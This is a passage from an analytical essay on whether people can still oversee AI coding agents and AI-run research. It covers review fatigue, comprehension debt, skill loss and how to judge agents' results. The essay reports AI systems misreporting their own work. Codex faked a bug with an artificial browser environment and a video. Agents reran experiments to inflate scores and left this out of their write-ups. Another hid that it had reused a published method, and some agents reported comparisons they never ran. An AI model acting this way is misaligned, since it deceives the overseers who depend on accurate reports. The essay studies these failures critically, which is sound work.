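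According to Mitchell and colleagues, a reviewer's ability to judge the AI's work declines over time because she gets less practice.

Training could also make careless approval more common. Developers often treat people's approvals as a sign that an agent did well, and may train later versions on them. If tired reviewers approve whatever comes with a short, confident summary, training will reward short, confident summaries. The next agent's work will then be easier to approve without thinking, even though no one intended this.

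Some parts of this argument are better supported than others. Approval fatigue is familiar to anyone who has clicked through a series of permission boxes, and researchers have long studied automation bias. The evidence that using AI agents weakens people's judgement is newer and relies partly on self-reports and a study of essay writing. The training loop is a reasonable hypothesis, since models trained on people's ratings have already learned to flatter them, but the authors don't show that it has happened with approvals of agents' work.

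One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned not to trust every search result. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people who use agents have to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan, rather than judge a page they can read, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to form stable habits. This reply is fair for live approvals but less convincing for code review, where the code doesn't change during the review and the reviewer can take as long as her employer allows.

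Their remedies include having reviewers write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, grouping related actions so people can judge them together, enforcing breaks, and making sure whoever approves a change doesn't benefit from its approval. They also suggest planting known errors in agents' work to see whether reviewers catch them. If a reviewer misses several, her employer has direct evidence that she needs a rest or more training. They warn that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that a company might use the results to judge employees' performance.

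All of these measures make approval take more time or effort. A company that adopted agents to save time may be reluctant to use some of that time for approvals. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI.

### Reading less, but more carefully

If people can't read everything AI produces, they should stop pretending to and spend their time on the changes that could do the most harm. This is a good reply to much of the concern that human review can't keep pace.

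Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes a week, 30 of which contain a serious bug, and has 100 hours for review. If reviewers spread the time evenly, they get six minutes for each change. Suppose this catches three of the 30 bugs. They could instead spend an hour on each of the 100 riskiest changes. If those contain 20 of the bugs and careful reading catches 60% of them, the team catches 12, four times as many, but the other 900 changes go unread.

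The advantage depends on knowing which changes are risky. If the team picked its 100 changes at random, they would contain about three of the bugs, and careful reading would catch about two. With these numbers, selective review is better only if the chosen tenth of the changes contains more than a sixth of the serious bugs. An experienced team could probably meet that standard just by picking out changes that affect payments, security or stored data.

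Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, offer some guidance on where people are most needed. They gave AI reviewers 1,800 past changes that had each introduced a bug people later confirmed. On the 1,000 open-source changes, the best AI reviewer found 72% of the bugs in its top five comments. It did worse on large, mixed changes and on bugs that can't be understood without reading distant parts of the code. Performance also dropped sharply on private company code, where bugs more often depended on knowledge of the project. Yang and colleagues recommend that both people and AI put more effort into reviewing more complex changes.

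Reserving human attention for complex changes is sensible, but Singh and co-authors found that people accept more incorrect revisions when code is complex. Reviewers on a team that does this would spend all day on the hardest part of the job. They would need much more time per line than average, and perhaps fewer hours of review a day.

AI review alone wouldn't make the unread changes safe. The best AI reviewer found 80% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the code was merged. If no person had read those changes, the other 20% could have been merged too.

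Risk is also harder to judge in research than in a product. A researcher might change one line of a scoring script so that it skips unanswered questions instead of marking them wrong. A model that refuses to answer hard questions would then score higher than one that tries and sometimes fails. This could reverse the experiment's conclusion, but the change is tiny and affects no customer, so a system that sorts changes by size or complexity would leave it unread. For research code, a better rule might be to read every change that affects how a result is measured, however short it is.

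The GitHub figures can't show whether projects already review selectively, because comments per line would fall whether reviewers skimmed everything or read the important parts carefully and ignored the rest. To tell which is happening, researchers would have to check whether the remaining comments are concentrated on the changes most likely to do harm.

A company could test selective review by randomly assigning some teams to skim every change and others to read only the risky ones carefully. Both groups would spend the same total hours, and the company would count the serious defects that surface over the next six months. It could also plant known bugs in both the read and the unread changes, so that the result wouldn't depend only on the defects people happen to notice.

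Even without an experiment, a team that reviews selectively should regularly read a random sample of the unread changes with care. If reviewers read 300 and find no serious bug, the team can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unread changes contain a serious bug that careful reading would catch. If careful reading catches only 60% of serious bugs, the upper limit on the share of changes with any serious bug is about 1.7%. For a team that leaves 900 changes a week unread, that could be up to 15 changes with serious bugs each week, so the team would need a much larger sample before it could call the unread changes safe.

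## Whether teams lose understanding of their own code

Even if the unread changes contain no bugs, nobody on the team knows the code they add. A team that merges 900 of them a week will soon be running mostly code that none of its members know. Programmers have begun to use the terms "comprehension debt" and "cognitive debt" for the gap between the code a team runs and the code at least one member understands.

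The name comes from technical debt, an older term for shortcuts in software that save time now and make later changes harder. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI* (2025) compares it to a loan. The principal is the work of cleaning up the code, and the interest is the extra effort that every change takes until someone does that work.

Unlike technical debt, which is a property of the code, comprehension debt is a property of the team. Suppose two companies run identical copies of a program, but one wrote it over five years and the other bought it last week. Their technical debt is the same, but the buyer has far more comprehension debt. Similarly, if the only engineer who understands a company's billing system leaves, the company's comprehension debt rises even though the code hasn't changed.

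Comprehension debt is hard to detect because code can be clean and pass every test while the people responsible for it don't understand how it works. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) points out that software can scan code for duplicated passages but can't detect what developers don't know.

Ahmad credits the term to Jason Gorman, a software development expert who wrote about it in September 2025. Gorman argued that when AI speeds up the writing of code, understanding the code becomes the limit on how fast a team can work, and that a lack of understanding causes problems when the team has to debug or change the code. In August 2026 he discussed why readable code matters even when AI writes it, on SE Radio's *Jason Gorman on the Effective Use of AI for Software Development* (2026).

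Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, called the same problem cognitive debt in February 2026. She linked it to Naur's idea that a program is a theory in its makers' minds, and thinks it is probably a much bigger threat than technical debt as agents spread. In his March essay *Comprehension Debt*, Osmani (2026) treats "cognitive debt" and "comprehension debt" as synonyms. He adds that people usually take on technical debt deliberately and notice it slowing them down, while comprehension debt builds up without anyone choosing it and leaves them falsely confident.

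Osmani counts all code that no person genuinely understands as comprehension debt. Ahmad counts only the understanding that a team lacks and needs in order to maintain and change its code, which is more useful for deciding what to worry about. Similarly, according to *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education*, a review article from September 2026, people can use AI heavily and still have little comprehension debt, while a single critical component that nobody understands can create a lot. For example, a research team might safely ignore how ten thousand lines of an internal dashboard work, but be in serious trouble if nobody understands the fifty lines that score its models.

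### How the debt builds up

Teams usually start to lose understanding of their code through a reasonable decision. For example, a researcher asks an agent for a program that selects training data. The tests pass, the output looks right, and two more changes are waiting, so she merges it without working out how its parts fit together. Her colleagues then wrongly assume that she understands the code because she reviewed it. Osmani describes comprehension debt as the sum of hundreds of reviews like this one.

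A month later, someone wants the program to handle a new kind of document. Before agents, an engineer would have had to study the program to change it, which would have restored some of the team's understanding. Now the engineer asks an agent, which reads the code, makes the change and adds tests. He learns very little, and the first researcher's rough idea of the program is out of date.

Teams also lose understanding of their code when people leave. Suppose a team understands 80 of the 100 modules in its codebase. Each month, agents add ten modules, and the team learns three of them. The agents also rewrite four modules that the team understood, and nobody studies the new versions. After a year, the team understands 68 of the 220 modules, or 31%. If the only person who understands 15 of those 68 resigns, the team is left with 53, or 24%.

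Most of that percentage drop comes from new modules, which do no harm if they are unimportant. The 48 rewritten modules are more worrying because people still think they know how those work, so they may rely on outdated knowledge.

*Beyond the 'Diff'* (Casserini et al., 2026) uses the term "agentic entropy" for the way agents' changes gradually move a program away from its intended design. An agent often sees only part of a codebase, so each change can be correct by itself and still conflict with the overall design. The drift leaves technical debt in the code, such as duplicated logic. As the code gets harder to follow, people lose their overall picture of it and become less likely to notice further drift.

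They illustrate this with a web shop where all database requests must go through one part of the program. A user asks an agent to make the product catalogue load faster. The agent stores a copy of the catalogue in memory and fills it by querying the database directly. The code passes its tests, the pages load faster, and a reviewer who reads only the changed lines sees nothing odd. If the company later adds a rule to that part of the program to hide recalled products, the catalogue will still show them, and an engineer who believes that every request goes through it won't know where to look for the problem.

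Casserini and colleagues made up the web shop example and report no measurements. They propose giving agents a machine-readable list of design rules, recording each agent's reasoning and actions, and showing reviewers a graph of the steps. In the web shop example, the list would have been enough, because a simple program could enforce the database rule without anyone understanding the change. This supports using automated checks, but somebody would still have to know the design well enough to write the rule down, and that gets harder as comprehension debt grows.

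### Evidence from students

Seven or eight weeks into an entrepreneurship course that Storey taught, one student team could no longer make simple changes to its own program. The students first blamed messy code, but when Storey questioned them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions.

Osmani cites this team in his argument about AI-generated code, but Storey doesn't say how much of the code AI wrote, only that the student teams were moving quickly. Students rushing to write all the code themselves could probably have ended up in the same position. Her story is good evidence that a team can lose track of its own program within two months, but not that AI makes this more likely.

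Ahmad's study connects the problem to AI more directly. It draws on 621 diary entries by 207 undergraduates at Karlstad University in Sweden, who spent eight weeks building an app in teams of four to six. They could use AI however they liked. The diaries didn't count towards their grades, so the students had less reason to hide what they had done.

Ahmad identified four ways in which students built up comprehension debt:

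- **Black-box acceptance.** Students pasted in code that worked without knowing why it worked. The trouble came weeks later, when they had to change it. One wrote of having "a really hard time to even understand simplest syntax of language".
- **Context mismatch.** Students showed a chatbot one function or error message and got back code that suited the fragment but not their project. They often lacked the understanding to adapt it.
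- **Dependency-induced atrophy.** Students who kept relying on AI spent less time reading documentation and working through errors themselves, which left them unprepared for harder tasks.
- **Verification bypass.** Students missed errors in AI-written code because they didn't know enough to recognise them.

Verification bypass is the hardest to fix because the other three contribute to it. A student who relies on AI learns less, so she becomes worse at catching its mistakes, and telling her to check more carefully won't help. But some students used AI to understand more, asking it to explain code or unfamiliar concepts. One student rewrote the AI's code and made sure to understand it before using it.

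The study has no comparison group, didn't test what the students understood, and doesn't report how many fell into each pattern. It is evidence that these patterns occur, but not of how often. Most of the students also used chatbots that couldn't see their project. Agents that read the whole codebase have probably reduced context mismatch, but they may have made black-box acceptance easier. One student said it was hard to fit ChatGPT's code into the project without understanding it. Agents also do the fitting, which removes that small obstacle to accepting code without understanding it.

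### An experiment with 52 engineers

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on whether AI causes the loss. The participants were 52 software engineers, most of them junior. All had used Python at least weekly for more than a year, but none knew Trio, a Python library for writing programs that switch to other jobs while one is waiting. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Half had an AI assistant that could see their code and would write the whole solution if asked. Then everyone took a quiz without AI, mostly about finding bugs, reading code and the ideas behind the library.

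Anthropic, which published the study, reports that the AI group scored 50% on average and the other group 67%. The gap was widest on debugging questions. A summary in the newsletter Engineer's Codex puts the overall gap at 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the other group in about 25, a difference that could be due to chance.

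AI saved so little time partly because several people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. People without AI made more mistakes, including mistakes about how Trio works. Shen and Tamkin think that group probably got better at debugging by fixing those mistakes themselves.

The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
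|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had AI write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix the bugs | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

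Osmani concludes that the way people use AI, rather than AI itself, destroys understanding. The table is consistent with that conclusion but can't establish it, because participants chose how to use the assistant. Engineers who ask how code works might have scored well anyway. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% is the average of two people's scores. The comparison between all AI users and everyone else is much stronger evidence, because the study assigned the assistant at random.

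The participants knew they would be quizzed, though Shen and Tamkin also told them to work as fast as they could. People at work don't expect a quiz, so they may pay even less attention to how the code works.

### Whether experts lose understanding too

These engineers were learning something new, while an experienced AI researcher has known for years how to train a model. A 35-minute task can't show whether she will forget how to do it, or how fast. Anthropic suggests that AI may speed up work people already know how to do and also make it harder for them to learn new skills, but says this needs more research.

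Still, even an expert is new to code that an agent has just written. She may know what a data filter is without knowing which documents this one throws away. The experiment is fairly relevant to that kind of knowledge, because it tested people on ideas they had used in their own code minutes earlier. If she made the effort, her experience would probably help her learn the details faster than a junior engineer could.

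*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracks 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025, and looks for signs of AI use in their practice records. Among ordinary users, those with stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, but this wasn't true of users who had made the rosters of two elite competitions. This may be because the competitions don't allow AI, so people who let it replace their practice are less likely to qualify, rather than because expertise protected those who did. An AI company could select people in the same way by testing them without AI when it hires them, but that wouldn't show what they can still do three years later.

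Making AI easier to use may increase the loss of understanding. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI help available, then without it again. People asked for help more often when it was easier to get, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. They chose whether to ask, so the experiment doesn't prove that asking caused the decline.

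Nobody has measured what years of working with agents do to professionals. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why this is difficult. Controlled studies can test what people learn, but they can't cover the whole population of AI users. Records from AI products cover that population but contain only the work people produced. The paper argues that this usual data would not reveal a large-scale loss of skills, not that such a loss is already happening. Bodkin and colleagues found that none of the measures Anthropic and OpenAI publish about automated research addresses what their staff understand.

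### Testimony from inside the companies

Without measurements, the public evidence from these companies is testimony by a few employees. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026), a long warning about the dangers of AI, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam says he barely looks at raw code anymore. He also writes that people in his field are losing both "the ability and the will" to make research that models carry out truly their own. In the part that Bodkin and colleagues quote, he says that researchers and engineers of every kind increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world".

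Selsam has worked on AI for more than fifteen years and was one of the early developers of Lean, so he certainly learned to read code. That makes his testimony more interesting but also harder to interpret, because he doesn't say whether he has lost the ability to read code or only the will. If he has lost only the will, he could start again right away, but lost ability would take much longer to restore.

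He is also arguing that future models could destroy humanity, which gives him a reason to emphasise the worst signs, but he should know whether he reads code himself. He fears that models may already be close to slanting their advice about AI safety. If he is right, a researcher who sees her work only through a model's summaries would be unlikely to notice the slant.

The Anthropic employee who had "no idea" what they had been doing noticed this only on days when everything broke. Their lack of understanding did no visible harm until something failed, much as Bainbridge would have expected.

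Another Anthropic employee described how work used to depend on small favours, such as helping a colleague get a script running. Each favour created "a little mutual awareness". Asking Claude is faster and leaves no favour to return, but the employee regards each request as a lost chance to work with a person. Helping with a script also teaches you what your colleague is working on and how it tends to go wrong. Team members who stop asking each other for help may understand their own work as well as before but know less about how the whole system fits together.

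At OpenAI, anyone can now use AI to build tools that depend on the company's shared data systems. When one of these tools fails, an infrastructure team that didn't build it often has to deal with the problem. "Nobody owns it anymore except us," one team member, Tang, told the publication Every. Technology workers have always inherited abandoned tools, but they could usually ask the person who wrote them.

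These remarks come from four people, and there is no way to know how typical they are, especially since employees who understand their work well have little reason to say so.

### Asking an AI to explain the code

If an AI can explain any piece of code on request, people may not need to understand it in advance. Suppose a team has 1,000 modules, and understanding one takes two hours when it is new, or four hours if someone works it out later with an AI's help. Studying every module when it is new would take 2,000 hours. If only 50 ever need attention, studying those later would take 200 hours. In that case, the team should wait to study a module until it needs attention, unless the lack of understanding causes damage that outweighs the 1,800 hours saved.

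Some evidence suggests this can work. The two engineers who had AI write their code and then asked questions about it scored higher on average than any other group, and they took only about four and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything. When Claude diagnosed the crashing training jobs at Anthropic, it could reproduce the crash and confirm the fix, so the engineer didn't have to take its explanation on trust.

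Programmers have also found ways to make explanations easier to absorb. Willison (2026) passes on a tip from Nathan Baschez, who asks the model for two versions of its plan, a technical one for itself and an entertaining essay to build his own intuition, and says this "works great". But neither he nor Willison reports testing whether someone who has read such an essay can fix the program, and a clear explanation can make readers think they understand more than they do. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident but missed silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a particular fault.

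An explanation can also be wrong. Luu, in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, describes asking OpenAI's coding agent Codex which past change had introduced a bug in a user interface. Codex first named a change from outside the period he had specified, then one or two others that were obviously wrong, and then a plausible one, which it said it had confirmed with a test. When Luu asked for a video as proof, Codex produced a convincing one in which the feature worked before the change and failed after it. Something still felt wrong to him, so he tried it by hand and found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to fake the bug.

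The next change Codex named was the right one, and Luu says the exercise still saved him a lot of time. The model was GPT-5 or 5.1, and current models may be more reliable. But Luu discovered that the earlier explanation was false only because he could run the program. If an agent gives a wrong reason for why one training method beat another, there may be no test that simple. The researcher might have to repeat the experiment, and would need to understand it well enough to know what to change.

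During an urgent failure, an engineer may need an AI to explain the code, since it can read the code far faster than she can, but acting on the explanation is dangerous if she can't judge it herself. Suppose a system is deleting training data, and an agent blames the storage software and recommends a restart. An engineer who knows that a restart also erases the last backup will refuse. One who doesn't know this might ask a second agent, but the system would keep deleting data while she did. At an AI company, the failure might also have taken down the model she would have asked.

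AI is also better at explaining what code does than why someone chose to write it that way. Storey's students could have asked an AI to describe every part of their program, but the reasons for their design might not have been in the code. Agents could leave a better record of those reasons than people do, because a company can save an agent's instructions, plans and logs, while most human discussions go unrecorded. But a saved record contains only the reasons someone gave, so if a researcher picked the second of three designs because it looked simplest, nobody can find a better reason in the log later.

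Nobody seems to have measured whether people can recover understanding in this way months after an agent wrote the code. The two engineers who succeeded in Shen and Tamkin's study asked their questions within minutes, about a small program they had just put together. For a better test, a company could pick engineers who have never seen a six-month-old, agent-written system and give each a day to learn it. Some would use AI explanations, some would read the code alone, and some would talk to the person who had directed the agents. Then, without AI, all of them would have to find planted bugs and predict the effects of a change. The company should also add a few false explanations to the AI group's material, to see whether anyone notices.

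### How this differs from ordinary legacy code

Companies have long depended on code whose authors have left. Many banks and airlines have run on this legacy code for decades. If organisations can survive without understanding their old software, perhaps agent-written code poses no new problem.

*50% Faster Code, 0% Better Understanding*, a programmer's blog post, replies that someone once understood legacy code, while nobody has ever understood some agent-written code. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI built a product with about a million lines of code that no person typed. But the engineers directed the work and cleaned up after it, so they probably know the overall design better than a newcomer to an old banking system would. Whether anyone who knows the design still works there therefore matters more than whether a person wrote the code.

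People have also found most of the faults that matter in legacy code that has been used for twenty years, and its strange features may be there for a reason. Casserini and colleagues mention delays and apparently redundant checks that protect old systems from rare failures nobody documented. If an agent removes them, the code can pass every test and then fail in use. Code that an agent wrote last night has not been through those years of use, and it has no original programmers who know how it works.

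Companies often cope with legacy code by changing it as little as possible. An AI company can't do that with its training system, because it modifies the system for every new model. One of Storey's warning signs of cognitive debt is that people hesitate to make changes because they fear unintended consequences. If agents make the changes, that hesitation may disappear, and the team would lose the warning sign.

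A team can prevent this kind of ignorance, though, by studying the code before accepting it. Storey suggests requiring at least one person to fully understand each AI-generated change before release, recording why the team made it, and meeting regularly to rebuild shared understanding. Doing this for every change would take a lot of time, and the ten researchers with 320 changes a week didn't have enough hours even to review them all. They could apply the rule only to code that selects training data or scores models, and accept that they may understand the rest less well.

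Because agents can write code quickly, teams also have an option that owners of legacy systems rarely had. They can have agents replace an old module and study the new code as soon as it is written, instead of working out what the old code does. Sumner's agents replaced all of Bun in 11 days, but he knew the old program well and had tests that made more than a million checks. A team replacing a module nobody understands must first find out which of its behaviours the rest of the system relies on, including any that look pointless, such as a delay.

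## Whether people can judge research they did not carry out

Losing track of the code would matter less if people could still tell good results from bad ones. But a research director who reads neither code nor logs knows the results only through reports, scores and summaries. She uses these to decide what to fund, scale up or drop, so an error in a report can lead her to take the research in the wrong direction.

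### How a score can hide an unfinished run

A fictional case in the paper by Bodkin and colleagues suggests how this can happen. In this version, which uses made-up numbers, agents train three models, each with a different method. Each model's overall score is its average on five tests.

| Method | Arithmetic | Reading | Coding | Proofs | Long documents | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 76 | 72 | 50 | 42 | 64 |
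| B | 78 | 74 | 70 | 48 | 40 | 62 |
| C | 74 | 70 | 66 | missing, counted as 70 | missing, counted as 70 | 70 |

Method C's run reached its time limit before the last two tests, which are the hardest and slowest. The scoring script, which an agent wrote, replaces each missing result with the median of the run's completed results, here 70. This puts Method C first, even though it did worse than both rivals on every test it finished. If it had scored 46 and 38 on the last two tests, its overall score would have been 58.8, the lowest of the three.

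The director sees a chart with three bars, picks method C and gives it the next month's computing time. Nobody has lied to her, and a second agent reviewing the script might well approve it, because filling gaps with a median is common in statistics and does little harm when the gaps fall at random. Another team that repeated the comparison with the same script and time limit would also find that method C wins.

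She could have caught the problem without reading any code by asking for the full table with the gaps marked. But to think of asking, she would have had to know that runs sometimes stop early and that the script must handle those runs somehow, which anyone who has run many experiments knows.

She can't rely on agents to notice a broken score. The post *research loops*, published on a personal website, describes an experiment in which agents tried to improve a small model while the scoring function returned the same number whatever they did. Some agents didn't notice the fault, although a score that never changes is much more suspicious than method C's 70.

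### Reports that leave out the important part

Owen and Bye found that real agents' write-ups could mislead even when they contained almost nothing false. They gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each (a GPU-hour is an hour on one of the chips that train AI models) and no internet access. They then compared the gain from each model's training method with the gain from the published human method.

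On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human gain. But it made training much slower, and part of the improvement didn't come from the method. After correcting for both, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, contrary to the model's claim.

Both models had struggled to make progress and had then repeated almost identical training runs, which made a good score by luck more likely. Suppose a useless method leaves a model's score at 60 on average, and individual runs typically vary by about a point in either direction. The best of ten runs will average about 61.5. Compared with a single run of the old method, the useless method will appear to be about a point and a half better.

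The transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model from different points in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and only for some measures. Sol's didn't mention them. Both also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or drew on existing work. Owen and Bye aren't sure how much of this was deliberate.

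A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published human method, which was probably in its training data. It didn't mention this either, although it had searched the starting code for the method's abbreviation.

Human researchers also sometimes repeat an experiment until it works and publish the best run. A director could have caught most of these problems without the transcripts. Training a few more models with each method would have made most of the lucky gains disappear. Timing Sol's method would have shown that it was slow, and a colleague who knew the literature might have recognised the borrowed ideas. But each fault needed a different check, and the write-ups gave her little reason to order any of them. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the models' research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of delegating it.

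An agent could also fail to report an obstacle that changed the work. If it can't find this month's test questions and uses last month's without saying so, the director gets a score that looks like any other, and the report contains no false statement that might make her doubt it.

A company could make omissions easier to catch by requiring a fixed form with every result. The agent would have to state how many runs it started, how many finished, which files it couldn't open and what it did instead. To hide a failed run, it would have to make a false statement, and a program could check that statement against the logs. In the example of the three training methods, the form for method C would have shown five tests planned and three finished. But the form covers only the problems its writers thought to ask about, so they need to know how experiments go wrong.

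### What readers miss without the code and logs

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared how AI-written papers look with and without the files behind them. Three coding agents each wrote 39 papers across 13 areas of computer science. An AI reviewer that saw only the text gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, compared with 5.34 for human papers that a leading AI conference had rejected and 5.59 for those it had accepted. On this evidence, Claude Code's papers were about as good as those people submit.

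When AI reviewers could also open the code and logs, their scores fell by 0.85 points for Claude Code and 0.42 for OpenAI's Codex. This removed almost all of Claude Code's lead, which had been about half a point when reviewers saw only the text. A director who chose between the two agents by reading only their papers would have thought Claude Code was clearly better.

Some of the fall may have come from using different reviewers with a different checklist. The text-only reviewer was also a poor judge, scoring accepted and rejected human papers only 0.25 points apart, compared with 1.52 points for human reviewers. Zhang and colleagues' manual check is better evidence, because a number in a paper either matches the results file or doesn't. They found numbers or settings that didn't match in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of those by Kimi Code, an agent from the Chinese company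 Moonshot. In some papers, the agent reported comparisons it had never run.

Several newer models have since overtaken the ones all three agents used, and the low rate for Codex suggests that developers can make invented results rare. Software could also do much of the comparison between papers and files. But a reader who has only the paper can't tell an invented number from a real one, and the agent whose papers looked best without the files had mismatches between paper and files in almost a third of them.

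### What the experts could see

In another test, the judges had already written papers on the questions that the AI was given. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the tables of data that a model receives have changed in character. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on model use, plus computing time and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded what the agent wrote, as if they were reviewing for the conference.

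The agents did all of the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing failing machines, and produced complete papers. The original authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable, but they rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and were confident in their decisions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same weaknesses.

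The experts could see the main faults from the papers alone, without relying on the code. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute objected that the agent appeared to have picked the personality traits by hand and that one of its measures might be circular. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto pointed out that the agent had tried a few signals that didn't work and then concluded that no signal would, which he called "a huge leap". Both men had worked on the same question for months, and the agents' ideas resembled their own early ones, so they presumably had a good sense of how much more there was to try.

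Honest reporting also helped the experts judge the papers. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and the code and found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. In five cases a helper agent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught it each time. If the agents had concealed repeated runs, as agents did in Owen and Bye's test, the experts could have missed it however well they knew the field.

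It isn't clear why agents were honest in one test and misleading in the other. The choice of model can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both. It recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result for Kirgis and colleagues, but left out its reruns for Owen and Bye. One possible reason is that Owen and Bye's task gave it a number to raise. If so, directors who set clear numerical targets can compare results more easily but may get less honest reports.

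Readers may not be able to tell from a paper, even an honest one, how little an agent tried. On the question about changing data, the agent considered six approaches and dropped all of them within 14 hours, after small tests. It had more than four days left, but instead of starting again, it wrote a paper arguing that what it had been asked to build couldn't exist. It finished with over half of its model budget unspent. A director without Nguyen's knowledge might have believed the paper and ended the whole line of research. That director could have learned from the logs how early the agent gave up.

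AI reviewers found many flaws but didn't solve the problem. The agent's own reviewer saw only the finished paper and never recommended acceptance over many rounds. It raised many of the objections that the experts later made, but mixed them with minor complaints, and the agent mostly responded by adding caveats. A more lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports. A director who read only those reports would have learned of a favourable review. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the stricter reviewer recognised bad research or would have rejected any paper, because both papers were bad.

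The study has obvious limits. It covers two questions, and the judges knew that an AI had written the papers. They also had their own answers to compare the papers with. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design. But the scores seem too low to be explained by a slight bias.

Judging this well also takes days, according to Kirgis and colleagues. Suppose an expert needs two working days to review each paper, and each agent finishes one every six days, weekends included. Reviewing two agents' papers would then take up nearly her whole working week.

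### Why a fixed score makes judging easy

Judging was much easier in the April 2026 project on supervising a stronger model with a weaker one, in which Anthropic's agents closed 97% of the performance gap and two human researchers closed 23%. With the weak model's own result as the bottom of the gap and the strong model's result after training on correct answers as the top, the score was:

share of gap closed = (result − bottom) ÷ (top − bottom)

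If the bottom is 60% correct and the top is 80%, a method whose model gets 64.6% correct closes 23% of the gap, and one whose model gets 79.4% closes 97%. Someone can see which is better without knowing anything about either method. An agent could misunderstand why its method worked, or describe the method badly, and the score would still be right as long as the agent couldn't see or alter the correct answers.

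People did the difficult part of the judging before the agents started, when they chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. An open-ended question has no such rubric, so Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer theirs, and they failed at this. The difference between the two projects is therefore at least as much evidence about the tasks as about the agents.

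The 97% score also couldn't show whether the method would work on larger models, which Anthropic wanted to know. Trying it on larger models showed that the result didn't carry over cleanly. Such a test is also a very good way to judge research from the outside, but training a larger model can take months.

People would most need a weak supervisor when they don't have the correct answers. But without those answers they can't work out the top of the gap, so they can't calculate the score. They would have to decide whether to trust the method based partly on why it had worked before, and someone would have to understand why it had.

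Other fixed-score contests have similar limits. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from the AI company Prime Intellect, describes 153 runs in which 18 models competed to speed up the training of a small language model. Anyone can see which run was fastest, but the company isn't strongly convinced that methods from such a contest would scale up or that anyone would use them in real training.

### Judging proposals before there are results

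A director also has to judge research that nobody has done yet. *TASTE* tested how well models predict researchers' preferences between proposals, and it shows that the researchers found it hard to agree with one another.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions. Each proposal went to four of ten researchers, who had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. They scored it alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of researchers outside the pair 53% of the time, which is close to chance. After the discussion, agreement rose to 68% when the researcher felt strongly confident. Agreement did not clearly beat chance at lower confidence, or before the discussion at any level of confidence.

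The study's estimate that researchers agree 77% of the time covers only confident judgements about pairs of proposals with clearly different scores, which are the easier cases. It doesn't show how often the researchers are right, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked.

Discussing a proposal seems to be worth the time. Baig and colleagues found that discussion brought people's judgments closer to those of researchers who hadn't taken part, so the improvement can't just come from two people persuading each other. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread the proposal. A director who decides alone from a summary doesn't have the benefit of a discussion to correct their judgment.

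Models had different weaknesses. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the instructions warned against this. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of all pairs. It agreed on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but on a much smaller share of the other 18. A director who asks a model to compare proposals should at least ask twice, reversing the order the second time.

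The director should also find out how strict her AI judge is. *SoundnessBench* tested LLaMA-3.3-70B, an older open model. With standard instructions, it caught only 5.4% of the proposals that experts considered unsound. With harsher instructions, it caught 55.6% but also rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. The harsher judge is clearly more useful, but the director would know how far to trust its approval only if someone had tested it on proposals of known quality.

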